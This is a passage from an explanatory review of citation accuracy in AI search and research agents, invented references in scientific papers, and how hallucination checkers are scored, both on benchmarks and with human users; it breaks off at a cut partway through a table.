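In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge the citations given by four early AI search engines. Average precision, the share of citations that supported their statement, was 74.5%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, but its citations fully supported only 58.7% of its statements, a measure called recall.

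Medical answers had similar problems two years later. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup, a program that splits each answer into statements and checks them against the cited sources. They tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half the responses had at least one such statement.

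If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of five-statement answers would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁵). The actual share was under half, so the unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers. A language model judged whether statements were supported, but Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the model agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

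*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary AI search with "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The researchers put 303 questions to nine systems in August 2025. For each answer, their software built two grids of statements against sources. The first marked which sources each statement cited, and the second marked which sources supported it. "Citation accuracy", their name for precision, is the share of marks in the citation grid that also appear in the support grid.

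| System | Sources listed per answer | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

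An answer can list many sources and still be poorly supported. YouChat listed the most sources but never cited two thirds of them in its text.

The last column is less trustworthy than the one before it. Perplexity's reports had about 30 statements and six citations each, so an accuracy of 58% means three or four accurate citations per report. Yet the last column implies that almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that didn't help answer the question, which is hard to believe. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in one place and 50.3% in another. GPT-5 judged whether sources supported the statements, and its labels correlated at only 0.62 with human labels on a sample of 100. The software couldn't read about 15% of the pages and left them out.

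### Links that lead nowhere

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 study from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of an excerpt. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

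The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its 200 responses expressed doubt. Sometimes a tool named the right article but linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL. A reader could still check the text there, so this is more a problem of attribution than of evidence. The Tow Center ran each query once and acknowledges that the task was unusual.

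Rao and colleagues tested links in more typical research answers, using 100 questions in Chinese and English and ten models from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Links tested | Not working | Of all links, invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
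| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than the search models did on average. The agents' higher combined rate is therefore better evidence about Gemini's agent than about agents in general.

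Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent once worked, which suggests that it found them by searching an outdated index. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suspect that models like GPT-4o write some addresses without taking them from search results, though the researchers couldn't inspect the products to confirm this.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program, urlhealth, that tests links, and let them replace the bad ones. Non-working links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures leave out links that the program couldn't classify, which made up about a fifth of the total for GPT-5.1 and Claude. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.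 The experiment didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the sentences that cited them.

OpenEvidence is a search tool for doctors. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as invented. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the answers.

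### Where research agents lose the source

A deep research system often consists of several agents that search and summarise, and an "orchestrator" that coordinates them. A claim can become separated from its source whenever one agent passes work to another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors back through such systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

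Multiplied together, these figures mean that the orchestrator's citation mistakes made up about 58% of all errors in the final reports. In such cases the system may well have found the right page but cited the wrong one or none. Better record-keeping between agents should prevent some of these mistakes, but the two simple fixes that Hirsch and colleagues tried raised citation recall by only 5%.

### Invented references in scientific papers

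Some researchers copy references from language models into their papers without looking them up. In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, removed references to non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles, and then searched for the rest in Google Scholar.

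Some real references never match, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented ones from how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. If those trends continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The method can't show which references are invented or that a language model wrote them, although the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI use.

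Most affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85.3% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained when journals published the papers.

An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer invented references than Zhao and colleagues did. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises the audit's results for about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central. One in 2,828 papers had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive implies roughly one invented reference for every seven papers, since an average paper there has about 50 references.

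The methods probably explain much of this difference. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so they missed invented references that had neither. They counted a reference as invented only if its details didn't match and they couldn't find its title. Zhao and colleagues' estimate includes invented references without a number, but it could also include other kinds of unmatched title that have become more common since 2022. Both audits found a sharp rise, which is better established than either total.

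Studies of computer science conferences have had similar results. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the following year's.

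Publishers have begun to respond to fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Taylor & Francis sends an article back to its authors if it has suspicious references, and usually rejects it if more than a small proportion of its references are suspicious. PLOS is considering automatic screening of all its papers.

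### False alarms on genuine references

The available tools for automatic screening are poor at telling invented references from real ones. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors, wrong DOIs and references they couldn't verify. They then ran five free tools on the same documents.

| Tool | Problematic references caught, of 33 | Genuine references flagged, of 71 |
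|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

This RefChecker, which is unrelated to the 2024 program of the same name that splits answers into facts, missed only one problem but flagged half of the genuine references. At these rates, a tool checking 1,000 references, 10 of them invented, would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 500 real ones. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document, so the rates could be quite different for other papers.

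Many false alarms have ordinary causes. A tool may run a title together with a journal name when it reads a PDF, or search databases that don't cover the field. HalluCiteChecker, for example, uses only three databases, all strongest in computer science or related subjects.

The raw output of citation-checking software can be misleading. İlter's audit (a later version is titled *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*) reports that 17% of 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI were phantoms. But by İlter's own breakdown, 78.5% of the phantoms were real papers whose details the software had garbled, and only 5.1% were pure inventions, which is 48 references, or 0.9% of the total. *Testing Our Foundations* avoided this mistake by checking the software's 464 candidates by hand, and confirmed only 30.

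A general language model doesn't solve the problem either. The models tested on CiteAudit, a set of 6,475 real and 2,967 invented references, included commercial ones such as GPT-5.2. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that these commercial models caught many of the invented references but also flagged nearly half of the real ones as fake.

*AI-Powered Citation Auditing* reports a far lower rate of false alarms, under 0.5% of 1,212 references. But its AI auditor verified only 91.7% of references in the average paper, and the low rate presumably doesn't count real references that it merely failed to verify. Looking those up would still be extra work for an author.

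### A perfect citation to a wrong source

Even perfect citation recall and precision show only that an answer's sources support it. The answer is still false if it accurately repeats a mistaken news report, and it may be false if it relies on a retracted paper. A tool can look up whether a cited paper has been retracted.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no test that covers every step from a claim to its citation, the source passage, and the reliability of the source. A tool can score well on existing tests without checking whether the cited page is correct.

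Invented references may also make lookups less reliable over time. When enough papers cite a work that doesn't exist, Google Scholar creates an entry for it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their method accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing it, so it could have accepted an invented title that was cited often. A database entry built only from other papers' reference lists is therefore weak evidence that a source exists, and a lookup tool should require a publisher's record or the text itself.

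## Testing a checker in isolation

A checker's score on labelled claims is easy to calculate but can mislead, because it depends on how many of the claims are false and whether people labelled them correctly.

### Four ways to count mistakes

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on hallucination detectors, illustrates the usual measures with a small test that compares GPT-5 mini's verdicts on 1,853 answers with human labels. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to bring out common misconceptions.

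| | People: incorrect | People: correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini flagged the answer | 869 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini passed the answer | 4 | 897 |

Sensitivity is the share of false items that a checker flags, here 869 of 873, or 99.5%. Specificity is the share of true items that it passes, here 897 of 980, or 91.5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are false, here 869 of 952, or 91.3%. This precision describes a checker, whereas citation precision and the precision in F1@K describe an answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 95.5%.

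These figures overstate GPT-5 mini's performance because the researchers dropped 147 of the 2,000 answers they started with. Those answers were flagged at first but passed on a second check, and they were probably among the hardest.

Researchers use balanced accuracy because a checker that catches no errors can still score high on plain accuracy. If 95% of claims are true, a checker that passes every claim has 95% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

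Two checkers with similar balanced accuracy can still differ in how many unsupported claims they pass. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested the decision model Jev and GPT-6 Astra, which cost 187 times as much to run, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%. For anyone who uses a checker mainly to stop unsupported claims, that difference matters more than the similar balanced accuracy.

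The averaging method also affects the score. LLM-AggreFact's rules require computing balanced accuracy separately for each of its eleven collections, then averaging the eleven results. When Do Rosario and Atef instead pooled all the claims, Jev's score rose from 73.3% to 79.3%, though its verdicts were unchanged. Papers also differ in which label they count as positive. Hobbs and Hinson count "supported" as positive, so their "true-positive rate" is the specificity described here.

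### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a checker correctly labels 90% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and it checks 1,000 claims.

| | 5% of claims false | 1% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| True claims flagged | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Flags that are right | 32% | 8% |
| Passed claims that are false | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but there are many more true claims than false ones, so even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*,

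precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)).

As language models improve and *b* falls, a smaller share of the same checker's flags are right, and the claims it passes are more likely to be true. For half its flags to be right when 1% of claims are false, this checker would need a specificity of about 99.1% instead of 90%. It might also catch a smaller share of errors, if the ones that better models still make are harder to spot.

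This problem is hard to see on benchmarks because they usually contain many false claims. People had marked 47% of the TruthfulQA answers as incorrect, and 91% of GPT-5 mini's flags were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 38% of its flags would be right if 5% of the answers were incorrect, and about 11% if 1% were.

Real citation checkers already work at low base rates. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of references are invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are right, which implies that GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a real one. At base rates of 1% to 2%, even the best tool in the test raises four or five false alarms for each invented reference it catches. A checker that only looks up DOIs flagged the fewest genuine references, but its precision was middling because it also caught few invented ones. At a given base rate,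 precision depends on the ratio of the catch rate to the false alarm rate, *s* / (1 − *t*).

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can therefore create very different amounts of work. The largest collection in LLM-AggreFact, RAGTruth, has 16,371 claims, of which 7.8% are unsupported. GauntletScore and one of its components, decision model B, both have a balanced accuracy of about 88% on RAGTruth. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Hobbs and Hinson published.

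| | GauntletScore | Decision model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught, of 1,269 | about 1,152 | about 1,057 |
| False alarms | about 2,280 | about 1,133 |
| Flags that are right | 34% | 48% |

GauntletScore catches about 95 more unsupported claims at the price of roughly 1,150 more false alarms, or twelve for each extra catch.

Base rates don't fall steadily in every task. Hobbs and Hinson quote October 2026 figures from Vectara, a company that tests how faithfully models summarise a supplied document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. A developer therefore can't simply reuse a precision figure from a benchmark, and has to estimate the base rate for the answers the checker will be used on.

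### How well checkers score

Most tests cover only the judging step. *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares checkers that also find their own evidence. It combines several collections of language model output that people had labelled as true or false, and gives every checker the same ready-made claims, so it doesn't test splitting. The table shows the results on FacTool-QA, which has 233 claims, 56 of them false. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the published rates.

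| Checker | False claims caught | True claims passed | Flags that are right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-GPT, with GPT-4 | 63% | 88% | 63% | 76% |
| FacTool, with GPT-3.5 | 84% | 59% | 39% | 72% |
| FacTool, with Llama 3 8B | 91% | 38% | 32% | 65% |
| Perplexity | 38% | 88% | 50% | 63% |
| FActScore, with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 58% | 31% | 59% |

FacTool with GPT-3.5 caught most of the false claims, but it also flagged so many true ones that its overall accuracy was about 65%, below the 76% that a program would have scored by labeling every claim true.

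Wang and colleagues conclude that checkers are worse at identifying false claims than true ones, perhaps because searches for false claims return poor evidence. Their F1 scores exaggerate the difference. FActScore did about equally well on both kinds, identifying 59% of the false claims and 58% of the true ones, but its F1 was 0.40 for false claims and 0.68 for true ones because F1 includes precision and only 24% of the claims were false. The conclusion is better supported for Factcheck-GPT, which identified 87% of the true claims in another collection, FELM-WK, but only 44% of the false ones.

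Greater accuracy also took more money and time. Checking 765 claims cost about $15 and took half an hour with FacTool, compared with about $40 and nearly eight hours with Factcheck-GPT. All these checkers used models from 2024 or earlier, so checkers with newer models would probably do better.

The best results for current models are those on LLM-AggreFact, which supplies a document with each claim. GauntletScore had the highest published average in November 2026, a balanced accuracy of 79.51%, just above the 79.45% of the best single model, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson give their GauntletScore result a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%, so the two systems are tied. The top five single models are also within about a point of one another, so their order means little.

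Scores vary far more between collections than between systems. GauntletScore scored 91% on REVEAL, which tests steps in a model's reasoning, but 60% on ExpertQA, which has answers to specialists' questions. The six best single models also scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, not much better than guessing. Some collections are also small. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported summaries, so the plausible range for GauntletScore's 76% there is 70% to 83%.

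Even a tie at 79.5% may be slightly generous, because the test labels are public and any of the models could have seen them in training. Developers can also tune a checker to the claims they report results on. Do Rosario and Atef sent only Jev's less confident verdicts to Astra, so they had to choose a confidence threshold. The combination scored 75.8% when they chose the threshold using the claims they tested on, and 74.1% when they chose it using different ones. That difference of 1.7 points is larger than the spread among the top five. Hobbs and Hinson took more care than most to avoid such tuning. They fixed their rules before running the test claims, ran each claim once and published every verdict.

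*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, by LLM-AggreFact's maintainers, points out that the benchmark measures only grounding and doesn't test whether models know facts about obscure subjects. GauntletScore normally searches the web too, but Hobbs and Hinson switched this off for the test, so the 79.5% result doesn't measure how well the complete product checks an answer.

### SAFE and the claim of superhuman checking

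In the best-known comparison between a checker and people, Google DeepMind compared the verdicts of its search-based checker, SAFE, with those of crowdsourced annotators (people hired online to do small tasks) on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of the facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. The developers' paper claimed that such systems "can achieve superhuman rating performance".

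Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to the word "superhuman". He said it might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat's article supports his objection and argues that SAFE should be compared with expert fact-checkers, and that readers need to know the annotators' qualifications, pay and working methods to interpret the result.

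Comparing SAFE with crowd workers is reasonable because they had done the labelling it was meant to replace. Doing that work better at a twentieth of the cost is useful even if an expert would do better still. But the comparison supports only the claim that SAFE can replace crowd workers. A professional fact-checker can phone a source, look for an original document or recognise that a claim is too vague to settle, and the experiment didn't include anyone doing these things.

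SAFE's accuracy also remains uncertain. If SAFE and the annotators were both right every time they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76) and the annotators on at most 79%. Both figures are upper limits, because an annotator and a search program can easily accept the same common error. The 76% comes from only 100 disagreements, so it has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

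Wu and colleagues' study of medical citations is better evidence against Marcus's objection. In it, a language model performed comparably to physicians, although it only had to compare statements with sources it was given.

### When the labels are wrong

If annotators are wrong in three quarters of their disagreements with a program, their labels are also a doubtful standard for testing other programs. The measures above all treat the labels as correct, so they count a checker's correct verdict as an error whenever the label is wrong.

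Many developers avoid the cost of annotators by labelling answers automatically. They ask a model questions with known short answers, then use software to compare each response with the known answer. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which was designed for evaluating summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between. If this sequence has *m* words, the response *a* words and the known answer *r* words,

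ROUGE-L = 2*m* / (*a* + *r*).

Researchers often count a response as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. Suppose the question is when Pluto was discovered and the known answer is "1930". The correct response "Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930" shares one word with it and scores 2/7, or 0.29, so the software labels it a hallucination. If the known answer is "18 February 1930", the wrong response "18 February 1931" scores 4/6, or 0.67, and passes.

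*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o mini judge with three human annotators on 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini. Each caught 96% of the wrong answers. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision, which contradicts the paper's results. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed, so the gap in precision is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

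Bad labels can make a weak detector look strong. The paper also examines detectors that estimate how uncertain the model was when it wrote an answer, without using outside evidence. They are scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. One simple detector, based on the probabilities of the words in an answer, scored 0.85 on answers from a Mistral model with labels from ROUGE-L, but only 0.58 with labels from GPT-4o mini.

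This is a drop of 31% from the original score, which leaves the detector close to guessing. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. On a Llama model's answers to trivia questions, however, the same detector did slightly better with the new labels. Measuring the length of an answer worked about as well as some of the complex detectors. This is probably partly because ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores, which makes a detector that responds to length seem to find hallucinations.

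A language model that supplies labels can make a different mistake by treating everything missing from the known answer as false. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers as factually correct or not, then asked seven language models to do the same with different instructions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. If two raters agree on a share *p* of items and would agree on a share *c* by chance,

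*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two of their human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on a subset of the answers.

The table gives the results for two of the models on 300 answers from Mistral, of which 147 were correct.

| Judge | Instruction | Correct answers flagged, of 147 | Agreement with people (*κ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Flag what the known answer doesn't support | 144 | 0.02 |
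| GPT-5.4 | Flag contradictions and false details | 40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flag what the known answer doesn't support | 28 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flag contradictions and false details | 24 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 took the first instruction literally and flagged almost every correct answer, usually because the answer added true details. In effect, it checked whether a very short text supported the answer, while the people checked whether the answer was true. Claude was much less sensitive to the wording. A benchmark labeled by GPT-5.4 with the first instruction would have been almost useless for testing truth, even though GPT-5.4 is a leading model.

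Human labels contain errors as well. Seo and colleagues looked for them in 1,749 claims from 14 collections, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, whose maintainers say experts made the labels. Four language models judged every claim. When a model disagreed with the label and other models rated its reasoning as sound, two people examined the claim, which took about four minutes per claim. Of the 344 claims they examined, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the models had misjudged only 68.

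That makes 6.7% of all claims mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. The true rate of wrong labels is probably higher, because nobody re-examined a claim if all four models agreed with its label. With 6.7% of labels wrong, a perfect checker would score only about 93%, and small differences between checkers can easily come from the wrong labels. When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, and o1's F1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

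Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined disagreements in two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each summary matched its article. Two people then settled cases in which the two models and the original label didn't all agree, 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

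| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models disagreed with the label | 21 cases | 63 cases |
| People sided with the models | 15 (71%) | 55 (87%) |
| GPT-5 mini's accuracy, before and after | 86.0% to 90.2% | 88.7% to about 91.0% |
| Gemini's accuracy, before and after | 87.7% to 96.2% | 86.9% to about 90.7% |

The SummEval accuracies after relabelling are estimates, because nobody re-examined the other 142 cases. The design also favoured the models. Both adjudicators were authors of the paper, and they saw each model's written reasons, while the original annotators had left only a label. If the adjudicators couldn't agree, a majority vote decided, and each model's verdict counted as one vote. Cases where both models' verdicts matched a wrong label were never reviewed. The study is good evidence that many of the original labels are questionable, but to estimate fairly how many, the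 adjudicators would have to not know which verdicts came from a model.

When people check text for errors, their most common mistake is to miss some. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that the explanations of errors in DeFacto, an older collection, often left errors out. The researchers wanted to reuse these explanations but could use only 25% of them unchanged. To find the missing errors, they had a language model suggest as many as possible and then rejected the bad suggestions themselves. Two of the researchers reviewed 150 examples, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73.

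Annotators agree much more closely when they have an answer key. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, two annotators compared the responses of 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Their kappa was at least 0.94 for every model. By contrast, Seo and colleagues' annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims they examined, though those were the disputed cases. When agreement is high, a checker's score depends less on who did the labelling, but the labels can still be wrong because both annotators will repeat any error in the key.

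### What a test without users can and can't find

Once the labels exist, testing is cheap. Running the whole LLM-AggreFact benchmark costs up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model, according to its maintainers. A developer can test every new version of a checker on the same claims and see whether a change has made it worse. This works best when the evidence is fixed. A checker such as SAFE depends on what Google returns, as The Decoder points out, so its score can change from month to month even if its code stays the same.

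Testing in isolation can also show which stage is failing, but only if researchers design the test for that. Wang and colleagues scored only the final verdict, so their results don't show whether Perplexity missed 62% of the false claims in FacTool-QA because it searched badly or because it judged badly. Giving the checker the right evidence separates the two causes. In the AVeriTeC experiment described earlier, most of the errors came from the search. Researchers can test splitting in a similar way, by comparing a checker's verdicts on claims it split out itself with its verdicts on claims that a person wrote.

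Test collections also leave out much of what appears in real answers. Before Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels, they used a language model to remove about 42% of their examples as too vague to verify. A product can't discard that share of an answer's statements without telling the reader something about them. Benchmarks also count a correct flag as a success even if a reader wouldn't have noticed it, wouldn't have believed it or already knew that the claim was false.

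## Testing a checker in use

A checker gives a verdict, and a person then decides what to believe, copy or act on. User experiments compare the decisions of people who have the checker with those of people who have a different one or none.

### From the checker's accuracy to the user's

A checker helps only if people look at it, believe it when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. Let *u* be the chance that a person looks at the checker, *n* their accuracy if they don't, and *a* the share of the checker's verdicts that are right. If people who look are right with probability *r* after a right verdict and *w* after a wrong one, their overall accuracy is

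(1 − *u*)*n* + *u*[*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*].

Testing a checker in isolation measures only *a*. The other quantities depend on people and on the tool's design, so they can't be inferred from a benchmark score, which is the argument for testing the checker in use.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured several of them in an early experiment. Groups of 16 people judged 20 claims each, half of them false. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, and a third saw a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs. The last two columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

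| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The explanation and the paragraphs raised accuracy by about the same amount, but people took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. However, people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. When Si and colleagues asked for their reasons, many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

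ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. If everyone read the explanations, the formula gives 0.78 × 0.87 + 0.22 × 0.35, or 76%, which is close to the measured 74%. People would have been right 78% of the time if they had accepted every verdict, so their own judgement added nothing to the checker's, although with 16 people per group the small difference may be chance. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes. The experiment's method is still useful, because the average alone would not have shown that people were right only 35% of the time when the explanation was wrong.

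Later studies have mostly measured whether people relied on the AI and left out the steps before that. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI help. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined whether people tried to verify anything, and only two examined whether they doubted the answer. If a tool fails in such a study, the researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it or believed it too readily.

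### A checker that caught 90% of false headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 to check 40 political headlines, half of them true. They then showed all 40 headlines to each of 2,159 US adults.

| | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
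| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each set, one group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's checks, a third could click a button to see those checks, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people. DeVerna and colleagues measured "discernment", the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points.

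The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing. ChatGPT's checks did not improve either measure. People who had to see them scored 4.5 points lower on belief discernment than people who saw only headlines, with a margin of error from a 10-point loss to a 0.9-point gain.

The clearest harm came from ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain verdicts. Belief in a true headline fell by 13 points when ChatGPT labelled it false, and belief in a false headline rose by 9 points when the verdict was uncertain. Only six of the 40 headlines were in these two groups, but they account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost (0.2 × 12.75 + 0.1 × 9.12). The checks also had one good effect, raising willingness to share by 11 points for the three true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed.

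ChatGPT's accuracy in this study depends on how one counts "unsure", although people often cite the study as a case of an accurate checker that failed in use. If only the verdict "false" counts as a flag, ChatGPT had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, a balanced accuracy of 85%. But it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 16 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT could do little to raise belief in true headlines because it confirmed so few of them. Researchers could have anticipated this from a test in isolation that reported all three verdicts separately, but such a test could not have shown that people would become more inclined to believe a false headline after reading that ChatGPT was unsure. Many of the "unsure" replies began by saying that the event was possible, and some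 readers may have taken that as mild support.

The comparison with human fact-checks is also slightly biased towards the humans. Participants knew that ChatGPT had written its checks, but nobody told the other group who had written theirs, so some of the difference may come from the label. ChatGPT 3.5 also often responded that it had no information about an event, which a current model with web search could usually look up. The average result is therefore weak evidence about today's checkers. The findings on how readers react to wrong and unsure verdicts will probably hold for longer, because they concern readers rather than the model.

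The optional version gave some information about *u*, the chance that people look. On average, participants opened slightly more than half the checks, but about half the participants opened nearly all 40 and the rest opened seven or eight. People who opened a check were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. People may have opened checks for headlines they already found plausible, so this doesn't prove that the checks persuaded them.

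### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran the experiment that best shows what an average can hide. An AI tool had read three news articles about threatened animals and filled in a table with five facts from each, such as where the study took place and what it found. The 162 participants, members of the US public, marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers they saw were wrong.

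Each participant had one of three kinds of support: the full article as a PDF, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, or an explanation written by a language model.

| Support | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
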